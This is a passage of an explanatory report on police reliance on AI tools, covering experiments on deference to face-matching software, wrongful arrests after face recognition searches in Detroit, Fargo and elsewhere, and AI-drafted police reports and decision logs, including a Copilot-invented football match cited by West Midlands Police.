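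Separating these explanations would require a control group of women who got no protection, which would be indefensible. The Star's claim that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall is plausible, but it is hard to verify for the same reason.

A study that could detect deference would record each officer's judgement before showing them the AI output. It would then show different officers different outputs for the same case, including some the researchers knew were wrong. Researchers can't show officers wrong outputs in real cases where women are in danger, but they can run this kind of study with photographs.

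### What happens when software judges a face first

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to compare pairs of faces, and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the photographs. A second group also saw labels, attributed to a computer, that identified each pair as the same person or different people. A third group saw the same labels but believed they came from a human. Half of the volunteers who saw labels saw a given pair labelled "same person" and the other half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels contained no useful information, though the volunteers didn't know that.

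| Label on the pair | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A "same person" label thus produced about eight more false matches per 100 non-matching pairs than a "different people" label. Sensitivity measures how well somebody can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Researchers calculate it by converting the two percentages to positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. The criterion is minus half the sum of those converted values, and a higher value means the person wants more resemblance before declaring a match. The labels moved the criterion, which means they changed how much difference between faces volunteers were willing to overlook. They had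 no clear effect on sensitivity, although the study can't rule out a small one.

The human label had the same effect as the computer label, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. This suggests that some of what looks like deference to machines is deference to any earlier answer. A detective who says "I think it's him" while handing a colleague two photographs may bias the comparison as much as the software would.

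Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that overruling a wrong label is harder than reaching the right answer unaided. Participants generally did better when the label left a pair of faces unresolved than when it was wrong. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm influenced people more when the faces were masked. Poor CCTV images probably have a similar effect, which would make people rely most on the software when the image is hardest to judge.

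Police facial recognition returns lists of candidate faces, which are harder to check than a single pair of photographs. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested 48 untrained people, seven specialist facial examiners and 24 Australian passport staff who reviewed such lists at work. Each participant had 18 seconds to compare an applicant's photograph with eight faces the software had chosen from more than a million, and to say which, if any, showed the applicant. The applicant was in half of the lists.

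The passport staff got 48.1% right and the untrained group 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%, because they picked the wrong face less often, but they missed faces that were there about as often as the other groups did.

White and colleagues point out that a powerful search makes the reviewer's job harder, because a database of a million people contains many lookalikes and the software is good at finding them. The Police National Database is far larger than that. Recognition software has improved since 2015, so the right face is probably in the results more often, but the wrong faces are probably also more convincing.

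None of these participants was a police officer, and the White study did not measure deference, since the software classified no face as a match or non-match. It did show that a human check offers little protection if the person checking isn't good at the task.

### Time pressure and persuasive outputs

A more recent experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), came closer to the ideal design. In it, 129 American residents judged 78 pairs of faces. Participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, then saw a facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong on six pairs, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

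The system's help raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Participants switched to a correct answer from the system 1,513 times and to an incorrect one 138 times, a ratio of about eleven to one. This is good evidence that software can improve decisions. But participants would have scored 92.3% if they had accepted every answer. They rejected a lot of good advice and also accepted bad advice, and their accuracy on the six pairs fell after they saw the system's mistakes.

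Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds to look, compared with 14.8% when they had ten. The software improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. They didn't accept significantly more of its errors under time pressure, but the software made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Participants' confidence seems to have mattered more than time pressure. When the software was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time if their first answer had been a guess, and less than 7% of the time if they had been sure.

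The photographs disappeared before participants gave either answer, so they could not look again. A detective usually can, and might do better as a result, but one with 30 other cases may not take the time.

The form of an output may also discourage checking. A similarity score is not the probability of a match, though officers could easily read it as one. Hua and colleagues took their scores from a recognition system that counted anything from 0.4 upwards as a match. It gave a pair of different people 0.39 and a pair showing the same person 0.42, so it classified both correctly. Someone who read 0.42 as a 42% chance of a match would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A score of 0.9 from another system could make a match seem more likely than it is.

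Officers may well find errors in AI-generated prose harder to catch than errors in a face match. A person comparing faces has both photographs available, but someone reading a summary of 60,000 messages sees nothing that might contradict it without going back to the messages. The summary may also read as if a careful person had written it. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, recounts how senior West Midlands officers repeated claims from Microsoft Copilot, including a reference to a football match that never took place. Neither this incident nor the face experiments can show how often officers repeat false claims from AI-generated text.

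### Selective adherence among Dutch officers

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch street-level officers and used the answers of 124, who completed 294 scenarios between them. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places.

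The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place most officers would favour. Cash machine robbers tend to escape by fast car, for instance, so officers expect them near the motorway. The system recommended the expected place in some scenarios and the alternative in others. It sometimes added a short explanation.

Officers trusted the system more when it agreed with their professional intuition. When the system gave no explanation, their trust averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale for expected recommendations and 4.73 for unexpected ones. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already thought, rather than trusting it blindly. They cite an earlier experiment in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that decision makers trusted AI recommendations more when the recommendations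 matched their stereotypes.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the numbers support. Even the unexpected recommendations scored above the midpoint of the scale, so officers trusted them somewhat. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers caught errors or rejected good advice. The researchers left out a group that received no recommendation because it didn't help test their hypotheses, and the published comparison therefore doesn't show how much the AI changed what officers would have done alone. Officers also encountered the system at most three times. As Selten and colleagues acknowledge, automation bias mainly appears in fields where people have used reliable systems for a long time. Dutch officers may behave differently after a year with a system that is nearly always right.

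Both habits can affect the same investigator. Participants in Hua's experiment deferred to the machine mainly when they were unsure, while Selten's officers preferred output that matched their own judgment. On the first day of the staircase case, the SIO has no settled theory and might accept whatever the software finds. Three weeks later, with a suspect in mind, the same SIO might accept only findings that fit the theory, and would feel that the software had independently confirmed it. A high rate of agreement between the SIO and the software could hide either problem.

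This gives less reason to hope that AI will correct human prejudice. An officer is less inclined to trust a fair system when it recommends against their hunch, and the human check adds very little when a biased system supports that hunch.

### Training

Telling people to be careful probably isn't enough. According to Hua and colleagues, participants in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments followed the on-screen labels even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels. Experience doesn't reliably help either. White and colleagues found no relationship between years in the job and accuracy among the Australian passport staff, who had worked there for eight years on average.

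The specialist examiners' results are more encouraging, but there were only seven of them, and their advantage might have come from training, feedback, colleagues or natural ability. White and colleagues cite studies in which feedback improved accuracy and others in which recommended training methods did not. Individual scores among the passport staff and examiners ranged from 20% to 85%, so the simplest improvement may be to test people and assign the work to those who score well. A force could do this fairly easily for face matching. Testing people's ability to check case summaries would take more work, because someone would first have to prepare summaries with known errors.

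Karanasios recommends training officers to question AI outputs regularly. The recommendation draws on a study of English police forces that was still unpublished in March 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether such training works.

### Explanations

The police evidence for the popular idea that AI systems should explain their recommendations is disappointing. In the Dutch experiment, an explanation raised average trust in unexpected recommendations from 4.73 to 4.98 but made no difference to trust in expected ones, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired officers and members of the public. The combined version increased the former officers' trust without improving their decisions. No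 version helped participants judge when to trust the system.

Increasing officers' trust is a poor aim in any case. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and others in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. An officer who can't check an explanation has to take it on trust, just like the recommendation. A link to the original message or recording, which some search tools provide, seems more promising because the officer can check the tool's output against the source and disagree with it, though these experiments did not test such links.

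### Judging before seeing the output

Everyone in Hua's experiment made a judgement before seeing the system's answer, and they still abandoned correct answers. Because no group saw the system's answer first, the experiment can't show whether judging first reduces deference. But judging first does make deference visible, because it leaves a record of what the person thought beforehand. An SIO who writes "I think this is probably a fall" in the decision log before opening the software's analysis can later show whether the analysis changed that view, and why.

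Keeping the human and machine judgements completely separate may work better. Hua and colleagues report earlier research in which statistically combining independent human and machine decisions was more accurate than either alone. For the street-camera image, the SIO could ask an officer who hasn't seen the software's ranking to compare the photographs. Howard's results suggest that this officer also shouldn't know whom the detectives suspect.

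Forming a judgment before seeing the output is less practical with search and summary tools, because police use them so that nobody has to read everything. An SIO can write down a hypothesis beforehand but can't form an independent view of 100,000 unread messages. Somebody could still read a small part of the material, such as the messages from the night of the death, before seeing the tool's output.

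### Planted errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. White and colleagues put matching faces in half of their lists, but they cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and warn that staff may do considerably worse at work than in the test. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 study, found that face recognition software helped people detect rare mismatches, though it could also bias them.

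White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff review, to measure how many they miss. The same method would work with known errors planted in a summary or a set of search results. Suppose a detective checks 200 outputs a year and the software gets two wrong. A detective who catches half of all errors has a one in four chance of catching both and looking perfect. With 20 planted errors, that detective would catch about ten and a more careful colleague perhaps 18, so a supervisor could tell them apart.

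White and colleagues did not test whether planted errors also make people more vigilant. People probably look harder when they expect to find something, but they might also learn to recognise the planted errors. Planting errors is also harder for police than for passport offices, because a false message in a live case file could mislead the investigation or end up in front of a jury. A force would have to run the test on a copy of a closed case, and detectives would probably know they were being tested.

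## Face recognition searches that led to wrongful arrests

American police have wrongly arrested at least 16 people because of a face recognition match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University's law school. The count appears in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report from September 2026. In most of these cases, several people handled the match beforehand, and any of them could have prevented the arrest.

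### How a search works

A search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. King (2023) describes the steps in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. The software finds the face in the image, resizes it and converts it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. It then compares this template with the stored template of every photograph in the gallery, the database being searched, and gives each pair a similarity score. One common score is the cosine of the angle between two templates *a* and *b*, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|). The score is 1 when the templates point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

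The software then ranks the photographs by score. Police can set a minimum score, in which case some searches return nothing, or have the software return a fixed number of faces however low the scores are. With a fixed number, the software returns a full list even if the culprit isn't in the gallery, and the top face is that of the innocent person it scores as most similar to the culprit.

A larger gallery contains closer lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched police mugshots for eight men after removing the men's own photographs. The best wrong match scored 0.18 on average in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of about 24,000. A poor probe image lowers the right person's score until it is hardly higher than the scores of strangers. Searches often combine a blurred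 still with a huge gallery, which makes it more likely that a stranger will score as high as the right person.

Some software is also less accurate for some groups. King and Bowyer found in 2019 that photographs of two different African Americans tended to get higher scores than photographs of two different white people, so the same minimum score produces more false matches for African Americans. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted eight people who were wrongfully arrested, seven of whom were Black.

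### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave police three stills from the video, and the following March a Detroit analyst sent them to the Michigan State Police. An image examiner there chose one and cropped it. King, a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers paid to analyse the search, estimates that the face in the image had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35 pixels.

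The state's system searched about 49 million photographs with two algorithms, each of which returned 243 candidates. A photograph from Robert Williams's expired driving licence came ninth on one list, and the other list didn't include him. His current licence photograph was in the same database, but neither algorithm returned it, which would be strange if he were the thief. The examiner also sent the still to an FBI system, which returned no candidates.

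The examiner rated the still "poor" and recorded that eight of the 13 facial features on her form were hidden or only partly visible. She selected Williams as a possible match anyway. Her supervisor received the still and the licence photograph without the other candidates, and approved her choice four minutes later.

The state police then sent Detroit a report with a warning in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification and that the match did not amount to probable cause, the reasonable grounds American police need for an arrest. Detroit's intelligence unit passed the report to the detective without comparing the faces. The detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to an employee of the security contractor. She had no training in comparing faces, had not seen the theft, and knew the thief only from the same footage, which a trained examiner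 had already judged.

Other evidence was available. Williams's lawyers say in their *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that detectives took no statements from people who were in the shop and collected no fingerprints or DNA. They also say that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time. The detective wrote in his warrant request that "Face recognition came back with a hit". The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective left out information that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the line-up were.

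Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video. Detroit police had had the footage and the licence photograph for ten months.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo police

In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to steal money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and the neighbouring city of West Fargo. West Fargo police searched for the photograph from a fake card with Clearview AI, a commercial face search product. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo detectives at their request.

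MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the Fargo detectives then assumed West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures, when it had searched only the card. A fraudster's fake card need not show the fraudster's own face, so even a perfect search could only have identified the person in the card's photograph, and police still needed to find out who had stood at the counter.

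According to Biometric Update, the detective appears to have checked the match only by comparing it with Lipps's social media pictures and similar photographs. Lipps's lawyers allege that he overlooked a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage didn't have. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. NewsTalk 98.7 reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before police took her to North Dakota. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after she had spent 163 days in custody and her lawyer had produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Police could have requested those records before arresting her.

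West Fargo's police department took a different view of what a match allowed it to do. Its detectives had the same match but charged nobody, because they didn't think they had enough evidence.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, has since temporarily banned his officers from using other departments' face recognition and promised training. The ban would have prevented this mistake, but searches of the state database can also return lookalikes. Requiring every result to include the probe image would probably help more, because the detective could then see what the software searched. Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that policies in West Fargo and at state level already prohibited officers from relying solely on a match.

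### Why a line-up adds so little

Corroboration is evidence that supports a finding without deriving from it. Detectives often seek it by showing a witness a photo line-up of the person the software found and five fillers, people they know to be innocent. If police suspect a man because of a fingerprint, a witness who picks him out provides corroboration, since an innocent man with a matching fingerprint would resemble the culprit only by chance. A face search, however, selects people because they resemble the culprit. If the man it finds is innocent, he is a lookalike, and the witness is likely to make the same mistake as the software. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that witnesses would of course pick such a man.

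In the staircase case, suppose a neighbour saw a man leave the house, and the SIO's team searches a still from the street camera. There is a 60% chance that the man is in the gallery, and if he is, the software ranks him first 90% of the time. The top candidate is therefore the right man with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. The neighbour would pick the right man from a line-up 80% of the time and a lookalike 40% of the time. All these numbers are invented. In 1,000 such cases the results would be:

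| Top candidate | Cases | Neighbour picks him |
|---|---|---|
| The right man | 540 | 432 |
| An innocent lookalike | 460 | 184 |
| Total | 1,000 | 616 |

The neighbour's choice raises the probability of guilt from 54% to 432 ÷ 616, or 70%. An SIO who thought of the lookalike as an ordinary innocent suspect might assume that the neighbour would pick him only 10% of the time. The SIO would then expect 46 wrong picks instead of 184, and calculate the probability as 432 ÷ 478, or 90%. Three in ten of the men the neighbour picked would be innocent, but the SIO would expect only one in ten.

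Argueta and colleagues tested the effect on 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. The students learned a man's face from photographs, took a one-minute break and then looked at six mugshots one at a time. When the man was in the line-up, they picked him 55% of the time. When the researchers replaced him with the best wrong match from a gallery, the students picked this lookalike 8% of the time with a gallery of 500, 9% with a gallery of 5,000 and 20% with a gallery of 24,000.

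With the experiment's figures, the neighbour's choice would raise the SIO's 54% to 76% for the largest gallery and 89% for the smallest. So a line-up after a search has some value, and more than it had with the invented numbers. But Michigan's gallery was about 2,000 times as large as the experiment's largest, and its lookalikes were probably closer. The experiment used the faces of only eight men, all African American, and the students had studied each face for longer than many witnesses see a criminal. King, Williams's expert, is also one of the experiment's researchers.

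Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their wrong choices, but their evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked somebody were more confident with the gallery of 24,000 than with the gallery of 5,000, but not significantly more than with the gallery of 500. These averages also include students who picked a filler.

Police can make an unreliable line-up worse by steering the witness. In St. Louis, detectives ran a face recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and surgical mask, one of two who had beaten a security guard, and settled on Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then asked him to picture both men in a stocking cap, and when he chose Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and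 had him sign. This identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge watched the recording of the line-up and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Evidence unrelated to the man's face is much more useful. Suppose phone records would place the right man near the house 80% of the time, but an innocent lookalike only 2%. A phone record near the house would then raise the SIO's estimate that this is the right man from 54% to 98%. Even so, the SIO would have to check whether the man lived on the next street, since that would also explain the record.

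### How often police skip the other evidence

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 departments' records were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. The 23 departments are not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for departments in general. The people arrested were not necessarily innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty.

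One officer's report called a match "100%". In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500 and spent three days in jail over a fraudulent one for $36,000. As with the fake card in Fargo, police could not tell from the match whether the person in the picture had committed the crime.

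In June 2026, Robert Dillon sued over his 2024 arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from where he lives. According to his complaint, as reported in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, software included him in a list of possible matches, and the officer treated this as a near-certain identification. The officer also allegedly ignored a statement that the suspect was a regular customer, which was an obvious reason to doubt that the suspect lived so far away.

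In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger with a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger showed the police officer a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer arrested him anyway and said he suspected a conspiracy involving somebody at the state's licensing department. The officer trusted the match over the licence, which was the best evidence that the match was wrong. In January 2026 he testified that the arrest had required corroboration and that he had none.

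### The police case for searching

Police have good reasons to keep using face recognition. Nobody could look through 49 million photographs by eye, and a search can supply a name when a detective has no other line of enquiry. The best algorithms have reached 99.99% accuracy in US government tests on a database of 12 million mugshots, though only under ideal conditions. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal investigators used face recognition and then gathered phone location data and social media posts, which is how a search should be used. The investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions, but that total doesn't show how many of them needed a face recognition search.

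Useful figures on crimes solved with face recognition are hard to find, and inspectors found that British police forces generally haven't collected them. Few wrongful arrests are known, but the known cases are a poor guide to the total because American police seldom disclose that they ran a search. The tool may still rarely lead to wrongful arrests, as police could argue.

Witnesses misidentified people long before police had face recognition software. The Post cites a registry in which 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter, involved a mistaken identification by a witness. An imperfect search can be more reliable than a frightened witness's memory, but problems arise when police use a witness to confirm the search result.

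### Rules against relying on a match

Most of the departments in the Post's investigation that arrested people on a match alone were breaking their own policies. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor for Florence, defended officers' freedom to use "common sense and available methods". In November 2026 a federal judge took a stricter view of another Florence arrest when he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque although he wasn't at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case has not gone to trial.

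Detroit has the most detailed rules, which it agreed to in June 2024 to settle Williams's lawsuit. The city also paid him $300,000. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), police may not hold a line-up after a face search unless they have independent and reliable evidence against the suspect. A match and a line-up together are never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must write down the independent steps that established probable cause, and two supervisors must sign.

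Other rules address specific mistakes in the Williams case. Analysts must record the quality of the probe image and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up in the search. This record would have drawn attention to the absence of Williams's current licence photograph from the results. Line-ups may not use the photograph that the software found, and officers may not tell witnesses about the search. Witnesses must see one photograph at a time and state how confident they are.

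The requirement for independent evidence probably matters more than the signatures, because a supervisor who sees only two similar faces can do little except agree that they are similar. A list of the evidence at least lets the supervisor notice when there is none. A supervisor had approved the Williams match too. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement that the department created a policy with three independent sign-offs after his arrest. Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another search in 2023.

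Whether the settlement has reduced wrongful arrests is unclear. According to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024), Detroit must audit its cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor when it finds an arrest made without independent evidence. The ACLU's summary includes no requirement to publish the results. Lipps, Dillon, Killinger and Osorio were all arrested outside Detroit, but such cases take so long to surface that this is little evidence of whether the new rules work. A federal court can enforce the agreement until mid-2028.

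An Indiana statute quoted by Argueta and colleagues, in effect since 2026, bars police from holding a line-up after a face search unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. Under this law, the SIO in the staircase case would have to find other evidence, such as the phone record, before showing the neighbour any photographs.

Under these rules, police could not arrest any of the 616 men the neighbour picked in the example without other evidence, although 432 of them were the right man. An SIO investigating a suspicious death can usually justify the extra work of finding that evidence. A detective with a shoplifting case and 30 others may close the shoplifting case instead, and some departments will see that as a reason to keep arresting people on a match.

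## AI-written reports, statements and decision logs

Robert Williams's lawyers could reconstruct the Detroit search because the image examiner, the state police and the detective each left a written record. AI tools can now draft the records that others use to check an investigation, and an officer can sign a draft that contains nothing he remembered, decided or doubted.

Suppose the first constable to enter the dead man's house notices a smell of whisky and a loose stair carpet, but mentions neither aloud. She would probably include both in a report she wrote herself. Software that drafts the report from her body camera's audio would leave them out, and to add them she would have to notice they were missing while reading an account that already seems complete.

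An AI draft also removes a source of evidence. A report written from memory can confirm or contradict a recording, but a draft derived from the recording will tend to agree with it, so the agreement isn't corroboration. Recordings are usually better than memory for exact words, so a draft can correct some of an officer's mistakes, but a microphone doesn't pick up what the officer saw, smelled or suspected.

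### The invented football match

The best-known British example of an AI error in a police report comes from planning for a football match rather than a criminal investigation. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's safety advisory group, a committee that makes recommendations about large public events, on whether Maccabi's fans should attend. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, used 20 interviews and about 200 documents to trace what the force had told the group.

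On 1 October, a West Midlands officer spoke by video to Dutch commanders about disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam the year before. Nobody recorded the meeting. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. Six days later the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, briefed the safety group orally, and Cooke found no material inaccuracy in what he said. The gold commander, who set the overall strategy, then sent the group's chair a letter that exaggerated the Maccabi fans' part in the disorder. On 16 October the group advised that Maccabi should get no tickets.

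The advice caused a public row, and the chair asked the police to put their information in writing so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October. The silver commander's report for that meeting listed Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for something a language model makes up.

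The invented West Ham match appeared in writing eight days after the group first advised against selling tickets, and the police didn't mention it in the briefing on 16 October. Press accounts still often make it sound like a cause of the ban. Henrys, in *Police officer being investigated 'for using AI to create evidential material'*, writes that it helped police justify the ban. Cooke writes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. For the West Ham match, that can be true only if somebody ran the Copilot search before 16 October, and Cooke's letter doesn't include the search's date.

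The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and people seem to have made the other seven without AI. Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group, but the West Midlands report said that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river. It also said that several Dutch officers had been injured, when the Dutch police had described one officer with hearing loss. The report put the Dutch deployment at 5,000 officers, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced what the force told the safety advisory group and how strongly it made its case.

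More of the errors may have come from Copilot than Cooke knew. The Home Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises policing, published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) in February. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, reports that the committee had seen confidential evidence that Copilot had produced other inaccurate claims too. The MPs found that the force had failed to carry out "even basic due diligence", according to LBC. The Jerusalem Post adds that the force readily accepted evidence that fitted its assumptions about Maccabi's fans. Selten and colleagues found the same selective adherence among Dutch officers, but the consequences were much larger in this case.

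The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave Parliament two wrong explanations of where the West Ham match came from before he gave the right one. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) quotes all three. On 1 December he told the Home Affairs Committee that the match came from "social media scraping", and when an MP suggested an AI search, he replied "not at all". On 6 January he said "We do not use AI". He said an officer had found nothing in the system football officers use for reports on previous games, and had then searched Google. When the chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search.

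That Friday, while the force was preparing material for the inspectorate, Guildford learned that the match had come from Copilot. He apologised to the committee and said he had honestly believed what he told it. On 14 January the Home Secretary told the Commons that one of Guildford's officers had refuted his denial (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). Guildford retired two days later.

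It took the chief constable 11 weeks to find out where one sentence in his force's report had come from. If someone had written "Copilot, not checked" beside it, he could have answered the MPs immediately, and somebody might have looked up the fixture. The force had few such records of where its material came from. Cooke received no evidence of contemporaneous notes for several key documents, and found that officers had written records long after the events. Some of the report's material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, whose job included validating it.

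If Guildford's account of the search is otherwise right, the officer also had a warning, because the football system contained no report on an earlier match. There had been no such match. The officer seems to have treated the blank result as a gap to fill with another tool, and Copilot produced a false answer. Detectives could easily make the same mistake when checking a suspect's history, where there is often no record because nothing happened, but a language model may still produce something plausible.

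A false sentence in a document of eight or nine pages helped to end Guildford's career. It would probably have been a minor embarrassment without the denials. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating West Midlands officers, staff and the former chief constable over the ban, according to its *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026).

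### Decision logs in Derbyshire

The IOPC is also investigating a Derbyshire detective over documents much closer to an SIO's daily work. The allegations are that the detective used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, and also entered sensitive operational and personal data (IOPC, 2026). Derbyshire Constabulary reviewed the officer's use of AI internally and referred the case to the IOPC on 23 June 2026. The IOPC opened its investigation in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over 'inappropriate' use of AI* (2026), and has told the officer that it concerns alleged gross misconduct. The investigation was still open in late October, a week after the IOPC urged police chiefs to review their AI policies.

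The claim that the case concerns decision logs comes from a single unnamed person familiar with it. According to HuffPost Greece, that person told the Financial Times that a detective chief inspector allegedly used AI for such logs. The IOPC has not published the officer's rank or mentioned logs, and LBC calls the officer only a "senior detective". But the allegation the IOPC did publish is consistent with the Financial Times report, because policy decisions belong in such logs.

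The force had authorised Copilot for its officers in May 2025, with guidance on using it to draft reports and summarise information. Its conditions included a ban on entering operational, sensitive or personal data, which almost any report on a real investigation contains. An officer who followed the conditions could ask Copilot for a blank template or a summary of published guidance, but hardly for a log entry about a suspect. An officer who had heard that Copilot was approved for drafting reports might not have realised how little casework the conditions allowed.

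Derbyshire's ban on entering case data protects confidentiality. A force could also protect it by buying a more secure system, but that wouldn't make the reasons in an AI-written decision log the officer's own.

Suppose the SIO in the staircase case stops looking for a burglar because two detectives have moved to another murder and the rest of the team can't cover the work. The SIO asks an AI tool for a rationale, and it produces a paragraph about proportionality, the lack of forced entry and the absence of similar burglaries nearby, all of which may be true. A reviewer reading the log will conclude that the SIO weighed the evidence for a burglar and found it weak. If the SIO had recorded the real reason, the reviewer might have sent two more detectives.

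The tool could probably have written an equally persuasive paragraph for keeping the line of enquiry open, so a reader can learn very little from the rationale about why the SIO closed it. Nor can anyone reliably recover the reason by questioning the software later. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* points out that an AI system's explanation of an earlier answer may itself be generated text rather than a reliable record of how the answer came about.

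An AI-written decision log is even more likely to leave out the SIO's doubts than the reasons. An SIO who writes "I'm uneasy about the brother's account but can't yet say why" gives the next reader something to follow up. The software can't record that unease unless the SIO types it in, and it is the most useful part of the entry. Writing can also expose a weak decision. An SIO who struggles to finish the sentence "I am closing this line because" may decide to leave it open, but won't notice the difficulty if a tool finishes the sentence.

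The time stamp that Butler recommends makes it harder for an officer to invent reasons long after a decision. But an officer who decides on a hunch can now get a polished rationale from an AI tool within seconds, and an accurate time stamp will not show that the reasons came after the decision.

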